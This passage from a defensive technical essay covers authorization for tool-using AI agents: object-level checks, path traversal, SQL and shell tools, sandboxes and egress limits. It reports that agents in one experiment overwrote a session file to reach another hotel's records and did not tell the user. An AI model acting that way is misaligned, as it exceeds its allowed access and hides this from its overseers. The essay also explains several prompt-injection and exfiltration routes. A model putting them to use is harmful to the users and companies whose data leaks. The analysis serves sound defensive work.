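Whether those 26 answers are leaks is debatable. The user explicitly asked for the second hotel and had the right to see it, so many companies would want the assistant to answer. But the result shows that a check against everything a person may see can't enforce a narrower limit, such as one hotel per session. A prompt injection could therefore reach all three hotels, even though the task concerned one.

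Another attack is closer to the supplier's letter because the instruction was in a guest's note, inside a row that the tool returned. With the validated parameter, the attack succeeded in 9 of 66 trials, all of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Once the parameter was gone, no call that named another hotel succeeded. But in 12 of the 56 trials with the comparison request, the agent still obtained the other hotel's rows. These agents could run shell commands, and the test software kept the session's hotel in an ordinary file. Seven agents overwrote the file and five wrote a new one. None mentioned this in its answer to the user. Eleven were Gemini agents and one was GPT-5.4 mini; no Claude agent with a shell did this.

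The hotels' live system stores the session's hotels in a cryptographically signed token, which an agent can't change without the signing key. The system rejected every altered token that Baig and colleagues sent. So removing the parameter works only if the replacement value comes from a source the agent can't write to.

With the rule in the prompt, the comparison request also produced no leaks in 33 trials. Fifteen of those trials used the GPT-5.6 models, which had declined the request without the rule, so the evidence for the rule comes from Claude, which leaked in all 18 trials without it and in none of 18 with it. Baig and colleagues didn't test the rule on Gemini or GPT-5.4 mini, where it was most needed. Quarkslab's rule also stopped the direct request but failed against the document.

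Removing the parameter works for a patient who has one record, but a doctor with forty patients has to say which one she means. For such cases, Baig and colleagues propose a separate tool that lists only the tenants the person may use, and the server then checks the selection. But if the model makes the selection, it can still pick any of the forty, just as it could with the validated parameter. The doctor could instead choose the patient on the screen, outside the conversation, and the application could store her choice in the session. Ana could do the same for a single invoice, but not for a question such as "which of my suppliers raised their prices this year?"

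### A correct check on the wrong caller

The web remedy assumes the caller is the person whose rights should be checked. That assumption could easily hold for Quarkslab's tool, because its code ran inside the web application where John Doe had logged in. Many agents call a backend on another machine, which never receives the user's session.

Suppose Ana's company has followed OWASP's advice and put an object-level check on every endpoint of the invoice API. A tester who logs in as Ana and requests invoice 2077 is refused, so the API passes its security test. But when Ana asks the assistant for the same invoice, the assistant sends the request under the service account, which passes the check, and Ana gets the invoice.

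With the service account as `current_user`, the added condition from *ABSENTIA* would limit the query to invoices that belong to the service account. It owns none, so the assistant would find nothing, and a developer would probably exempt the assistant from the condition. That exemption would open every invoice to everyone who can talk to the assistant. To avoid this, the backend or the tool has to identify Ana as the requester.

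An agent also makes IDs easier to obtain. On the web, Ana had to edit the address herself. The model can reuse any ID it reads, and it copies a long random ID as easily as a four-digit number, so random IDs give less protection. If a search tool returns too many rows, the model can use the IDs in them for its next call. A document can also contain an ID that the requester has never seen.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to read `inventory.csv` and report a summary. Retrieved text included an instruction to read `payroll.csv` as well, and Gemma 3 4B, an open model, produced a request for that file. The request used a permitted action, reading a file, but named a different resource. The server returned the payroll file when the agent held a broad access token, and refused the request under every policy that limited the token to the task. This was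 a single run with a very small model, but with the same tokens, the server would respond the same way to that request from any model.

*OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* calls for a check in every function that accesses data "using an ID from the user". An ID from the company's own assistant needs at least the same check, even though it arrives from inside the system, because the assistant may have copied it from the user's message or from a stranger's document.

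### Cases in agent products and MCP servers

*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), from the security company Tenable, gives the clearest account of a missing object check in an agent product. Tenable's researchers built a travel agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents without writing code. They stored bookings with invented names and credit card numbers in SharePoint, Microsoft's document and list storage. They gave the agent restrictive instructions. They also chose the "get item" action instead of "get items", so that a customer would see only one reservation at a time.

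When the researchers asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent ran "get item" three times and returned the card details for all three. Each call was limited to one record, but customers could still reach other people's records because nothing tied a reservation ID to the customer asking. The researchers also got the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. This was a property-level fault, because the update action that customers needed for editing their bookings could also write to the price field. Like Quarkslab's, this test used a purpose-built agent, and no real customer lost data.

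The best-known incident with real data is harder to classify. Asana, which makes project-management software, introduced an MCP server in May 2025 and found a bug in it on 4 June. Asana told customers that the bug could have exposed information from their domain "to other Asana MCP users" (quoted in UpGuard, 2025). According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), the data included tasks, comments and uploaded files, and Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected. SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) reports that Asana disabled the server from 5 to 17 June and reset all connections to it.

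Asana's coding error exposed one organisation's data to another. A missing permission check on individual objects, a cache shared between customers, or a mix-up between their sessions could each have caused this. Lyons reported in *The Register* that Asana's incident report gave no details of the error, so the cause can't be determined from the public record.

Another real exposure had a simpler cause, missing authentication. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) identified 7,973 live servers and examined a random selection of those that offered tools without a login. Most looked like tests or demonstrations. One belonged to a company's customer-management system and exposed more than 5,000 records, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The company had meant it for internal use. The server didn't identify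 its callers, so it couldn't have checked their right to a record. This fault is now catalogued as CVE-2025-61510.

Willison (2025) describes an attack on Atlassian's MCP server that the security firm Cato demonstrated in June 2025. An outsider files a support ticket that contains instructions for the model. When an employee uses an AI action on the ticket, the model follows the instructions with the employee's rights, and internal data can end up in the outsider's ticket. As with the supplier's letter, an object check would not stop these calls, because the employee has the right to make them.

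## Which arguments let the model name the most?

An invoice number can reach at most 10,000 invoices in Ana's company. The recipient of an email can be anybody with a mailbox, and a file path can lead to any file on the machine where the tool runs. A missing check therefore costs more in some tools than in others. A developer can compare tools by asking three questions about each argument:

1. How many resources can the model name with it?
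2. What can the agent identity do to those resources?
3. Can the runtime tell, before the call runs, which resource the call will affect?

The table below applies these questions to Ana's assistant, with a few extra tools. The numbers are illustrative, based on a company with 400 employees and a server with 250,000 files.

| Argument | Example | What the model can name | What the agent identity can do | Does the runtime know the resource in advance? |
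|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | `get_latest_invoice()` | 1 invoice, taken from Ana's session | Read it | Yes |
| Choice from a short list | `get_open_invoice(choice)` | 5 invoices | Read them | Yes |
| Record ID | `get_invoice(invoice_id)` | 10,000 invoices | Read them | Yes |
| Recipient address | `send_email(recipient, body)` | 400 colleagues and every outside mailbox | Send company data in the company's name | It knows the address, but not who reads the mail |
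| File path | `read_file(path)` | 250,000 files | Read every file open to the account | Only after resolving the path |
| URL | `fetch(url)` | Every server the machine can connect to | Send requests from inside the company's network | Not reliably |
| Query or command | `run_sql(query)` | All 10,000 invoices at once, and every other table | Whatever the database account permits | Often not without analysing the query |

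The order is only a rough guide to danger. A tool that can delete any of five invoices may do more harm than one that can read any of 10,000. The number of calls matters too, because reading every invoice through `get_invoice` takes 10,000 calls, which somebody might notice, while a query needs only one.

Wide tools are common. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 1,856 tools from 100 popular MCP servers by function. About a third were for web access (14.8%), database access (7.1%), file access (6.1%) or terminal commands (5.0%). This isn't an exact count of wide arguments, because some of the database tools may take only a record ID. Only 7% of all 1,856 tools had a description that mentioned a security restriction or warned against misuse.

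Shi and colleagues suggest adding such warnings to the descriptions and having the model review its own calls. With both measures, exploits succeeded 0.13% of the time on a benchmark of 792 malicious prompts. The tool still accepts the same values, however, so the protection depends on the model following the warning.

### Recipients

The invoice database records who may read each invoice. But when Ana first writes to a supplier, no access list has an entry for that address, so the runtime can't look up whether she may write to it. Refusing all unknown addresses would prevent her from contacting new suppliers, while accepting them would let a line in somebody's letter send her mail to any address.

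Sending an email also puts a copy of the data on a machine that the company doesn't control, and changing permissions later won't bring it back. If Ana instead reads invoice 2077 by mistake, the company can correct her permissions, and the invoice stays in its database.

How much a bad recipient can receive depends on what the assistant has already read. The model has little to leak at the start of a conversation, but after it fetches Ana's 120 invoices, it could send all of them in one message. A proper rule would therefore have to cover the recipient and the content together. Ana's invoices and her company's 400 employees alone make 48,000 combinations, which is too many to list by hand, and outside addresses would add more.

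A company can use coarser rules, but each has an obvious gap:

- Allowing only the company's own domain blocks ordinary mail to suppliers.
- Allowing addresses in Ana's contacts lets in the supplier whose letter contains the injection, since Ana already does business with that supplier.
- Asking Ana to confirm each new address works only if she reads the question carefully.

The runtime can at least read the address before it sends anything. But the address may belong to a mailing list with 300 members, or to a mailbox that forwards everything elsewhere. Calendar invitations and document-sharing tools also have recipient arguments, even if the schema calls them "attendees" or "collaborators".

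Some tasks don't need a free choice of recipient. If Ana only wants a summary in her inbox, `email_me(body)` is enough, and its code can take her address from the session. A tool such as `reply(message_id, body)` limits the recipients to people who have written to her, a smaller set than `send_email` allows but one that still includes the supplier.

### File paths

The operating system follows a file path from folder to folder, and may end at a different file from the one the text suggests. Karp (2026) relays a comparison with a map and its territory in *String processing errors*, a thread on a capabilities mailing list. Security checks usually look at the string the model supplied (the map), but the operating system acts on the file it finds (the territory).

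Suppose the assistant may read only files inside `/srv/shared`. The obvious check, whether the path begins with that text, can fail in several ways.

The segment `..` means "the folder above", so the path `/srv/shared/../payroll/june.csv` begins with the permitted text but leads to the payroll folder. The tool therefore has to *resolve* the path (work out where it leads) before checking it.

Even without `..`, comparing only the beginning of a path isn't enough. The folder `/srv/shared-payroll` begins with `/srv/shared` but is a separate folder next to it, so the comparison has to match whole folder names.

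A *symbolic link* is an entry in a folder that redirects to another path. If `/srv/shared/latest` links to a payroll file, the text of the path doesn't show this, so the tool has to look up the link's target through the operating system.

A path check can also go out of date, because another program might replace a folder with a link after the tool checks the path but before it opens the file. Jonathan Shapiro, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, warns in Karp's thread that changes before, during or after path lookup can lead to different results. He adds that capability systems have this hazard too.

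A check can be correct but protect very little if it allows too much access. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists tools that can open an entire home directory when they need only one folder in it.

### Flaws in the reference servers

Anthropic publishes a reference MCP server for files. The operator gives it a list of allowed directories at startup, and the server is supposed to refuse every path outside them. On 30 March 2025, Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported two flaws in this check. Beber's *EscapeRoute* describes both in detail.

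Anthropic's filesystem MCP server checked paths by comparing prefixes, so it accepted any path that began with the text of an allowed directory, including paths in neighbouring directories with longer names. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in a database of known vulnerabilities, calls this a "colliding path prefix". Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* describes another researcher noticing the same comparison in a quick review of the public source code.

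The other flaw, described in GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), involved symbolic links. The server checked where a link led and raised an error if the target was outside the allowed directories. But the code that caught this error treated it as a sign that the file didn't exist yet, so it checked the folder containing the link instead. That folder was allowed, so the server let the operation continue.

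With the link flaw, an attacker could read and write files anywhere the server's account could, and Beber showed that write access could lead to running code. The link flaw required somebody to place a link where the server would follow it, and the other flaw required a directory with a suitable name. During one test, Claude accessed a directory outside its permitted list and only afterwards noticed this and remarked that it might be a security vulnerability.

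Anthropic released fixes for both flaws in version 2025.7.1, on 1 July 2025. A sound repair has to compare whole directory names and treat a refusal as final. It should check the parent folder only when the file doesn't exist.

New files need care even then. cMCP, a small project with its own file server, describes a case where a link pointed to a nonexistent file outside the permitted area. The lookup failed, so the code checked the link's own folder and name instead, and both seemed fine. The write then followed the link and created the file outside the permitted area. The server now refuses to write if the last part of the path is a link. On its own, a check like that still leaves time for another program to put a link there before the file opens.

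Anthropic's reference server for Git, a system that tracks versions of code, had a more basic fault. Even when an operator restricted it to one repository, a path argument could lead to others. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) describes the check on the path as incomplete, but the code printed in *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure* (Kennedy, 2026) takes the path straight from the model's arguments with no check at all. Version 2025.12.17 compares the path with the permitted repository before doing anything else. He, Patel and Wang point out that the check has to use the same resolved path that the tool will then open.

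One argument can also lead to many files, so a search tool has to check every file it opens. Openwall's *Vulnerability report* (September 2026) described a file server that checked for links in the folder where a search began, but followed any links it found inside.

Letting the operating system both check and open the path is safer. A participant in Karp's thread recommends that the tool open the permitted folder once and then have Linux or FreeBSD open a path beneath it. If the path leads out of the folder, the request fails. The system resolves and opens the path in one operation, so the tool doesn't rely on an earlier check that may be out of date.

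The operator can also run the tool under an account that can open only this folder. If the folder holds 2,000 files, a mistake in the path check exposes at most 2,000 files instead of the 250,000 in the table.

Neither measure checks whether Ana may read a particular file in the folder. If all 400 employees keep files in `/srv/shared`, even a perfect path check lets Ana read everyone's files. Matt Rice, in the same thread, notes that Hardy's story about the compiler involved no path tricks.

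### How common path flaws are

Estimates vary widely because researchers count different things. Kennedy reports the highest figure, with 82% of 2,614 MCP implementations using file operations "prone to Path Traversal" (escaping a permitted folder). But any server that reads files needs file operations, so this figure is weak evidence of how many servers have a flaw.

In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran code scanners on 222 popular MCP servers written in Python. The scanners reported possible path traversal in 82 of them (37%), but these warnings were not confirmed as flaws.

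Human review can greatly reduce such numbers. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used a language model to search more than 19,000 repositories, and just over 15,000 suspected vulnerabilities remained after a second pass. They took a random sample of 2,287, had another model reduce it to 438, and checked those by hand. Only 93 were real, about 4% of the sample, and 19% of those were path traversal.

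Oliveira and Fiser estimate about 770 exploitable vulnerabilities, but they multiply a rate per suspected vulnerability by the number of repositories. Applying the rate to the 15,000 suspected vulnerabilities instead gives about 610, of which a little over 100 are path traversal. The true number could be higher, because nobody checked the 1,849 cases that the second model discarded.

Two other studies confirm that the problem occurs in practice. He et al. verified 24 published MCP vulnerabilities up to February 2026, and five were path traversal. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers on the public internet in July and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, some of them path traversal. Published reports can't show how many servers have the flaw, and servers open to the internet may differ from those people run on their own machines.

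### The cost of many narrow tools

Narrow tools are less flexible. With a single `run_sql` tool, the model can answer almost any question about the invoices, but with `get_invoice` it would need 120 calls to find out which of Ana's suppliers raised their prices. If developers write a separate tool for each kind of question, the model has to read a long list of descriptions and choose between similar tools.

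Tools can add a lot of text for the model to read. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a set-up in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), or about 950 per tool. Tools can be much shorter, though. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), 29 tools needed only a little over 2,000 tokens, or about 70 each.

Choosing the right tool is the harder problem. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites studies in which models became less accurate as the list of tools grew or gained similar tools. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that going from 100 to 500 small scientific tools didn't consistently improve results and sometimes made them worse.

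The effect varies by model, though. In *InData* (2025), models answered questions about data using a fixed set of 100 tools. Large models did better with the full set than with only the tools each question required, while smaller models did better with only the required tools.

A runtime can also have many tools and show the model only a few. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu, 2026) tested a method that shows only the tool needed for the next step. Across 102 tasks and four models, the method reduced the visible tools from 100 to one and cut token use by about 90%, while matching the success rate of the best comparable method.

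These experiments vary the number of tools but not how broad their arguments are, so they don't measure what a developer loses by replacing one broad tool with several narrow ones. Narrowing an argument often adds no tools. In the experiment by Baig and colleagues, taking the hotel from the session removed a parameter and left the tool in place. Limiting `read_file` to one folder doesn't add a tool either.

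To answer Ana's question about prices, the company could add a tool, `list_invoices(supplier, since)`, whose code returns only invoices she may read. One call per supplier would be enough. But if somebody asked a question the company hadn't planned for, it would have to add another tool or do without an answer.

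## Why are raw SQL, shell and general HTTP tools the hardest to bound?

A company that can't foresee every question can give its assistant general tools instead. `run_sql(query)` runs any query the model writes, `run_command(command)` passes a line of text to the server's shell (the program that interprets typed commands), and `fetch(url)` requests any web address.

The number in `get_invoice(1041)` only names a record, but a query or shell command is a small program, and a URL can point to any server. One such string can reach thousands of resources, including some not named in its text. A query can select the invoices of whichever supplier charged the most last year, a command can build a file path out of pieces, and a URL can redirect to another one. A single string can also combine reading with writing, for example by copying rows from a private table into one that outsiders can see.

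Checking a `get_invoice` call only requires looking up whether Ana may read one invoice, but checking a `run_sql` call requires predicting what the database will do with the text, which depends on the database's own rules for quotation marks, comments, functions and stored views. If the check and the database interpret the text differently, a forbidden operation can get through. No program can determine for every shell script whether running it will touch a given file, so a checker has to reject some harmless commands or accept some harmful ones.

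The limits that hold best therefore sit where the effect happens, in the database, the operating system or the network.

### What a query can reach

Suppose Ana asks for the average invoice from one supplier. The model writes a query over the whole invoice table, and the query runs under the service account, which can read all 10,000 rows. The query doesn't contain the number 2077, so a check on invoice numbers won't block it, even if invoice 2077 is part of the average.

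The restriction has to apply before the database calculates anything, because filtering the result afterwards doesn't help. If the supplier sent 40 invoices and Ana may read three of them, the database returns a single number based on all 40, with no rows to filter out. The runtime could try to insert a condition into the model's query, but it would have to do so everywhere the query reads the table, including places hidden inside views and functions.

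Many developers start with a read-only flag, which limits what a query can change but not which rows it can read. The assistant can no longer delete the 10,000 invoices, but it can still read them all. *SET TRANSACTION*, a manual page for the PostgreSQL database, lists the commands that a read-only transaction blocks, such as creating or dropping tables and changing permissions. The list is the same for Ana and the head of finance, so the flag can't give them access to different rows. The page also calls this a "high-level notion of read-only" that doesn't prevent all writes to disk.

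### Read-only servers that could write

Even limits on these tools' effects have often failed. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) examines Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, which was supposed to let an agent read a database without changing it. For each call, the server opened a read-only transaction, ran the model's SQL in it, and rolled the transaction back.

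PostgreSQL enforced the restriction until the transaction ended. But the server's database library accepted several statements in one string, so a string written by the model could end the transaction and then run more statements outside it. In Datadog's example, one such string deleted every table.

A database account without write privileges would have prevented the deletion, and Datadog recommends using one in any case. It would not have prevented a smaller problem. The server reused connections, so a query could change a setting that then applied to the next caller. If a query set the time limit to one millisecond, for instance, other people's queries would fail until the server recycled the connection. The fixed server sends the query text as a *prepared statement*, which can contain only one statement, and closes the connection after every call.

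Anthropic released the server on 19 November 2024, and a researcher reported the flaw eight days later. Datadog independently reported it on 1 April 2025 and supplied a patch. Zed Industries, which makes a code editor, published the patch in its own copy of the server on 9 April. Anthropic corrected its source code on 29 May, six months after the first report, and archived the project the same day. The packaged version that most people install still had the flaw in August, when Datadog Security Labs counted about 21,000 downloads a week.

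Other servers tried to enforce read-only access by inspecting the text:

- A server called `@executeautomation/database-server` checked whether the query began with the word SELECT, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*. The check covered only the start of the string, and further statements could follow.
- Amazon's PostgreSQL server used a list of forbidden inputs. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a notice from September, reports that the list was incomplete, so crafted SQL could modify data beyond the read-only scope. Version 1.1.7 fixes this.
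- The server for Apache Doris, an analytics database, validated queries before running them. Chen (2026), in *CVE-2025-66335*, announced that some queries could bypass both the validation and the access restrictions in versions before 0.6.1.

An argument that looks narrow can have the same fault. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-51281 · Apache · Apache Doris Mcp Server* (2026), the Doris server also took a database name as an argument and pasted it straight into a query. The name was meant to designate a database, but its text could become part of the query itself. The server then ran the query without passing on the caller's authorization context, so a caller could get information about other databases.

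Trend Micro found a classic SQL injection flaw in Anthropic's reference server for SQLite. Anthropic had already archived the project and did not plan to fix the flaw, although other developers had copied the code.

Code can prevent this by sending values separately from the query, as Quarkslab's medical tool did. But most database systems don't accept table or database names this way, so the code has to check those names against a list of permitted ones.

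### Row-level security

AWS calls a database role with only the necessary privileges the strongest control, because the database then enforces the boundary no matter what SQL it receives. But an ordinary privilege covers a whole table, and Ana needs only 120 rows from one table.

*Row-level security* provides this finer limit. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* describes a policy as an expression that is either true or false for each row. The database evaluates it before the conditions in the user's query, with an exception for functions that cannot leak information, and it doesn't process rows that fail. In Ana's company, a table called `invoice_access` could list which employee may read which invoice, and the policy would be:

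```
CREATE POLICY permitted_invoices ON invoices FOR SELECT
  USING (EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM invoice_access a
    WHERE a.invoice_id = invoices.id
      AND a.employee = current_user));
```

Here `current_user` is the database role running the query. If the session uses Ana's role, then however the model writes the query, asking for all invoices returns 120 rows, an average covers only those 120, and asking for invoice 2077 returns nothing.

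The result depends entirely on that role. Suppose the policy is in place and the administrator has switched on row-level security for the invoice table:

| Role that the session carries | Rows returned by a query for all invoices |
|---|---|
| Ana's role | 120 |
| The service account, with no entries in `invoice_access` | 0 |
| The owner of the invoice table, by default | 10,000 |
| A superuser, or a role with the attribute BYPASSRLS | 10,000 |

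A developer who gets zero rows from the service account may be tempted to connect as the table's owner instead. The policy would then no longer restrict the assistant, even though it would still exist and every test under Ana's own login would still pass. Connecting as a superuser would be even worse. AWS warns that administrative roles can read stored credentials and end other people's sessions. In PostgreSQL, a superuser's query can also read files and start programs on the database server, so `run_sql` becomes a shell tool as well.

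Raw SQL also makes it harder to set the user's role safely. Many applications log in under one powerful account and then switch to the user's role, or store the user's name in a session variable that the policies read. This works if the developer has written every statement. With `run_sql`, the model could write SQL that switches the role back or overwrites the variable, much as some agents in the hotel experiment by Baig and colleagues overwrote the file that held the session's hotel. The connection should log in as Ana from the start, which requires the company to pass her identity to the database.

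Row policies still leave some gaps. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, they don't apply to the command that empties a whole table, so Ana's role must also lack the privilege to run it. They don't apply to checks for duplicate keys either. If Ana's role can add invoices, trying to add one numbered 2077 will fail and reveal that invoice 2077 exists.

A policy that looks up rights in a second table, as this one does, can also have a race condition. Suppose an administrator removes someone's access and edits the record in the same transaction. If that person's query is waiting to lock the record for an update during the transaction, it can return the new content under the old rights.

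Even with row-level security, a prompt injection in a supplier's letter can make the assistant read all 120 of Ana's invoices with one query.

### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases and offers an MCP server for developers who want an agent to work on them. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a set-up with this server, which Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, summarises:

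1. A customer files a support ticket. Its text tells the agent to read a private table of access tokens and add the contents to the ticket.
2. A developer asks Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to list the latest tickets.
3. The agent reads the ticket and follows the instructions. It queries the token table and writes the result into the ticket's messages.
4. The customer opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

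The agent connected under a role called `service_role`, which bypasses all row-level security. Supabase responded in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that its server doesn't bypass these protections, but conceded that the server ran with higher privilege in this case. Both descriptions are accurate, because the policies were switched on but the role was exempt from them.

A check against the developer's rights would probably not have stopped the attack either, since a database administrator can usually read the whole database. A role created for this one task, whose read access was limited to tickets, would have stopped it. The attack also needed only one tool, because `execute_sql` could both read the tokens and write the reply. The attack was a demonstration, and Supabase wrote in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

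Supabase first wrapped query results in a warning against following instructions inside them, according to a Supabase engineer on Hacker News. The engineer said that the company's tests included weaker models and that the published attacks had stopped working, even on Claude Haiku 3.5, but called these measures mitigations, not a solution. A commenter compared them to cleaning up a stranger's JavaScript before running it with full trust, which he said had never worked. Supabase later wrote that such measures reduced the risk without eliminating it.

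The other changes limit what the server can do. In read-only mode, the server runs queries as a PostgreSQL user without write privileges, so the database enforces the limit. Anthropic's server had relied on a wrapper that the query could escape. A developer can also restrict the server to one project or switch off groups of tools. These are settings in the server's address, and Supabase recommends them by default. If a developer leaves out the project setting, the agent can access every project in the account.

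Read-only mode would have blocked the third step of the attack, because the agent couldn't have written the tokens into the ticket. But the agent could still have read them, and if it could also send email or fetch web pages, it could have leaked them that way.

Supabase now advises developers not to connect the server to production data or offer it to their customers, because it acts with the developer's permissions. Supabase has a separate server for an application's users, which works through a web API. Keeping real data away is the most reliable of these measures, since a development database with invented customers has few secrets to leak. But it doesn't help Ana, who needs answers about real invoices.

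### Tools that write the SQL themselves

A company can let a model work with real data without letting it write SQL. Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes a server with seven fixed tools, such as `read_records`, `update_record` and `aggregate_records`. An operator lists the tables, views and stored procedures the tools may use, and sets which roles may perform which operations on which fields. The model fills in the tools' arguments, and ordinary code builds the SQL.

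Microsoft deliberately left out queries written by a model, mainly because complex queries, which people most want a model to write, are also the most likely to contain subtle mistakes. The fixed tools also prevent the flaws described above, in which a string escapes its wrapper, provided the code that builds the SQL is sound.

Fixed tools don't determine which rows Ana may read. If every employee's role may read the invoice table and no rule restricts rows, `read_records` can return all 10,000 invoices. The simplified example in Microsoft's announcement gives anonymous callers every permission on a table of customers, which is fine for an illustration but would be a serious mistake in production. A tool that runs stored procedures can also do whatever those procedures do. And some questions will need a query that the seven tools can't express.

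### Shell commands

An operator who gives an agent a shell often writes an allowlist of commands, such as `cat` (which prints a file), `find`, `git` and the project's test runner. Even a short list like this hardly limits what the agent can reach.

`cat` prints any file that the account can open, so an agent allowed to run it can also read the payroll folder. `find` can start another program for each file it finds, and `git` can contact other servers and run scripts stored with a project. The test runner is the broadest of the four because it executes the project's code. If the agent can edit that code, it can use the test runner to run any program it can write.

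Before running a command line, the shell replaces variables with their values and expands wildcards into lists of files. One line can also contain several commands. A check that looks only at the first word misses all of this. The tool can avoid the problem by starting the program directly, without a shell, and passing the arguments as a separate list. This is worth doing, but it doesn't stop a call to `cat` with the path of a payroll file, which is a valid argument whether or not the caller has the right to read that file.

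A *sandbox* limits the resources a command can reach instead of restricting the command's text. The operating system runs the command in an environment that contains only the directories the operator has mounted (made available there). If the operator mounts only `/srv/shared` and an empty scratch folder, the command can't reach the payroll files. This holds whether the model wrote a path in full, assembled it from pieces or got it from a script, because the operating system applies the limit when the command tries to open the file. The operator can also mount the shared folder as read-only and let the agent write only to the scratch folder.

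To protect Ana's colleagues, the sandbox has to match her rights. If she is allowed to read 150 of the 2,000 shared files, the runtime should mount only those 150 and start a fresh sandbox for each conversation, so that no files are left over from someone else's task. The runtime has to look up her rights first, and if she loses access partway through, the files stay mounted until the runtime removes them.

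Isolation is the strongest remedy for shell tools, though it leaves several things open:

- The agent can do anything it likes with the mounted files. It can delete whatever is writable, and an injection can make it misuse files that Ana is entitled to read.
- A password or access token inside the sandbox gives the agent whatever rights the token has outside it. Operators often put such tokens in environment variables, which every command can read.
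- Some mounts undo the isolation. A container is a common kind of sandbox, and if it includes the control socket of the software that manages the containers, a command inside can usually start a new container with access to the whole machine.
- Containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw there can let a command out. A virtual machine has its own kernel and gives the command less to attack, but it takes more memory and usually starts more slowly.

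A sandbox without the session file would have prevented the leaks through the shell in the hotel experiment, as long as the reservation tool ran outside the sandbox.

Limiting which directories are mounted also does not restrict network access. A command that can read an invoice and open a connection can send the invoice out of the sandbox, so the operator has to restrict the sandbox's connections separately.

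### Web requests

The `fetch` tool runs on the company's server, which can connect to machines that outsiders can't. In *server-side request forgery* (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address that the attacker can't reach directly. The server is a confused deputy, and its ambient authority is its position in the network. Some internal services accept any request from inside the network without a password.

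Suppose the supplier's letter links to an internal page for managing the company's invoice system. The supplier can't open that page, but the assistant's server can. A cloud machine can also reach a *metadata service* at a fixed internal address, which returns information about the machine, often including temporary credentials. The large providers offer protection that requires a special header or a preliminary request. This stops a simple `fetch(url)`, but not a tool that also lets the model choose the headers and method.

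A check on the URL's text has weaknesses much like those of a check on a file path:

- **Different readings.** The same numerical address can be written in several ways, and two pieces of software may disagree about which part of an unusual URL is the host name. The check may approve one host while the tool connects to another.
- **Name resolution.** A host name is only a label, and its owner decides which numerical address it leads to. An ordinary-looking public name can lead to an internal machine. The owner can also change the answer between the check and the connection.
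- **Redirects.** A permitted page can reply that its content has moved to another address. Many HTTP libraries follow such a reply automatically, without repeating the check.

A sound tool looks up the host name once, refuses internal addresses, connects to the IP address it checked, and repeats these steps for every redirect. It's safer to enforce the limit in the network. The operator can run `fetch` on a machine with no route to internal systems and send its traffic through a *proxy*, an intermediary that forwards only permitted requests. If a firewall blocks every other way out, the limit also applies to shell commands and any library that makes its own connections.

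These measures protect the company's internal machines, but data can still leave. Even a web request that only reads a page sends its URL to the page's server, and the model writes that URL. If a supplier's name and an amount take 40 characters, Ana's 120 invoices take 4,800, which fit into three URLs with 1,600 characters of data each. The server can log those URLs even if the page doesn't exist. So a rule that permits only "read" requests doesn't stop `fetch` from sending data out.

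An *egress allowlist* is a list of the outside hosts that a machine may contact. If the assistant needs only the tax office and a currency service, the list has two entries, and a request to the supplier's server fails whatever its URL contains. The list works best when the assistant needs a fixed set of hosts, but it still has gaps.

The worst gap in a host allowlist is a permitted site where anyone can open an account. If the list includes a site for sharing code or documents, an attacker can receive stolen data through their own account there. The attacker's account and the company's share a host name, so a proxy can distinguish them only by examining the rest of the request, which it must first decrypt if the traffic is encrypted.

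A permitted site can also act as a relay. Translation and link-preview services often fetch other pages on request, so the assistant can reach an attacker's host through an approved one.

Looking up a host name can leak data too. The name can contain text chosen by the model, and the query may reach a server run by the domain's owner before any web connection begins. The operator therefore has to prevent the sandbox from looking up arbitrary names and let the proxy look them up after checking them against the list.

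An allowlist doesn't work for an assistant that has to read whatever a web search returns. Where a narrower tool is enough, it is a better choice. One example is `get_exchange_rate(currency)`, whose code contains the address. For open-ended reading, the company can run `fetch` in a separate agent that has no access to invoices. That agent can still follow bad instructions on a web page, but it has no invoice data to put into a URL. This protection fails if anyone passes the agent Ana's data along with the question.

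### Why developers keep these tools

Datadog acknowledges that a conventional application wouldn't let users run arbitrary SQL, but that agents often need more open-ended tools. A programming agent that can't run commands can't test its own work. An analyst may ask a one-off question, and writing a special tool to answer it would take more time than the answer is worth.

Narrow tools aren't automatically safer than general ones. If a company runs 30 narrow tools under the service account, it needs 30 correct object-level checks, and one omission can expose the whole invoice table. A single `run_sql` tool that logs in as Ana is limited by her database permissions, which an administrator can inspect and test in one place. I'd expect this to protect her colleagues' invoices better than the 30 narrow tools, though it still gives an injection more freedom within her own data.

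Human approval is a weaker reason to keep a general tool. Supabase recommends approving each call by hand, but warns that people will tire of it. Calls to these tools are also harder to judge. Ana can easily judge a request to read invoice 1041, but for a forty-line query or a shell script she would have to predict what the database or shell will do with it. The automatic checks failed at that same task, and most employees don't read SQL.

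## What changes when each call is checked against the requester's rights?

Many of the remedies so far work only if the system that holds the data knows that a call is for Ana. Row-level security needs her database role, and an object-level check needs her as the current user. Once a backend has her identity, it can apply one rule to every call the assistant makes:

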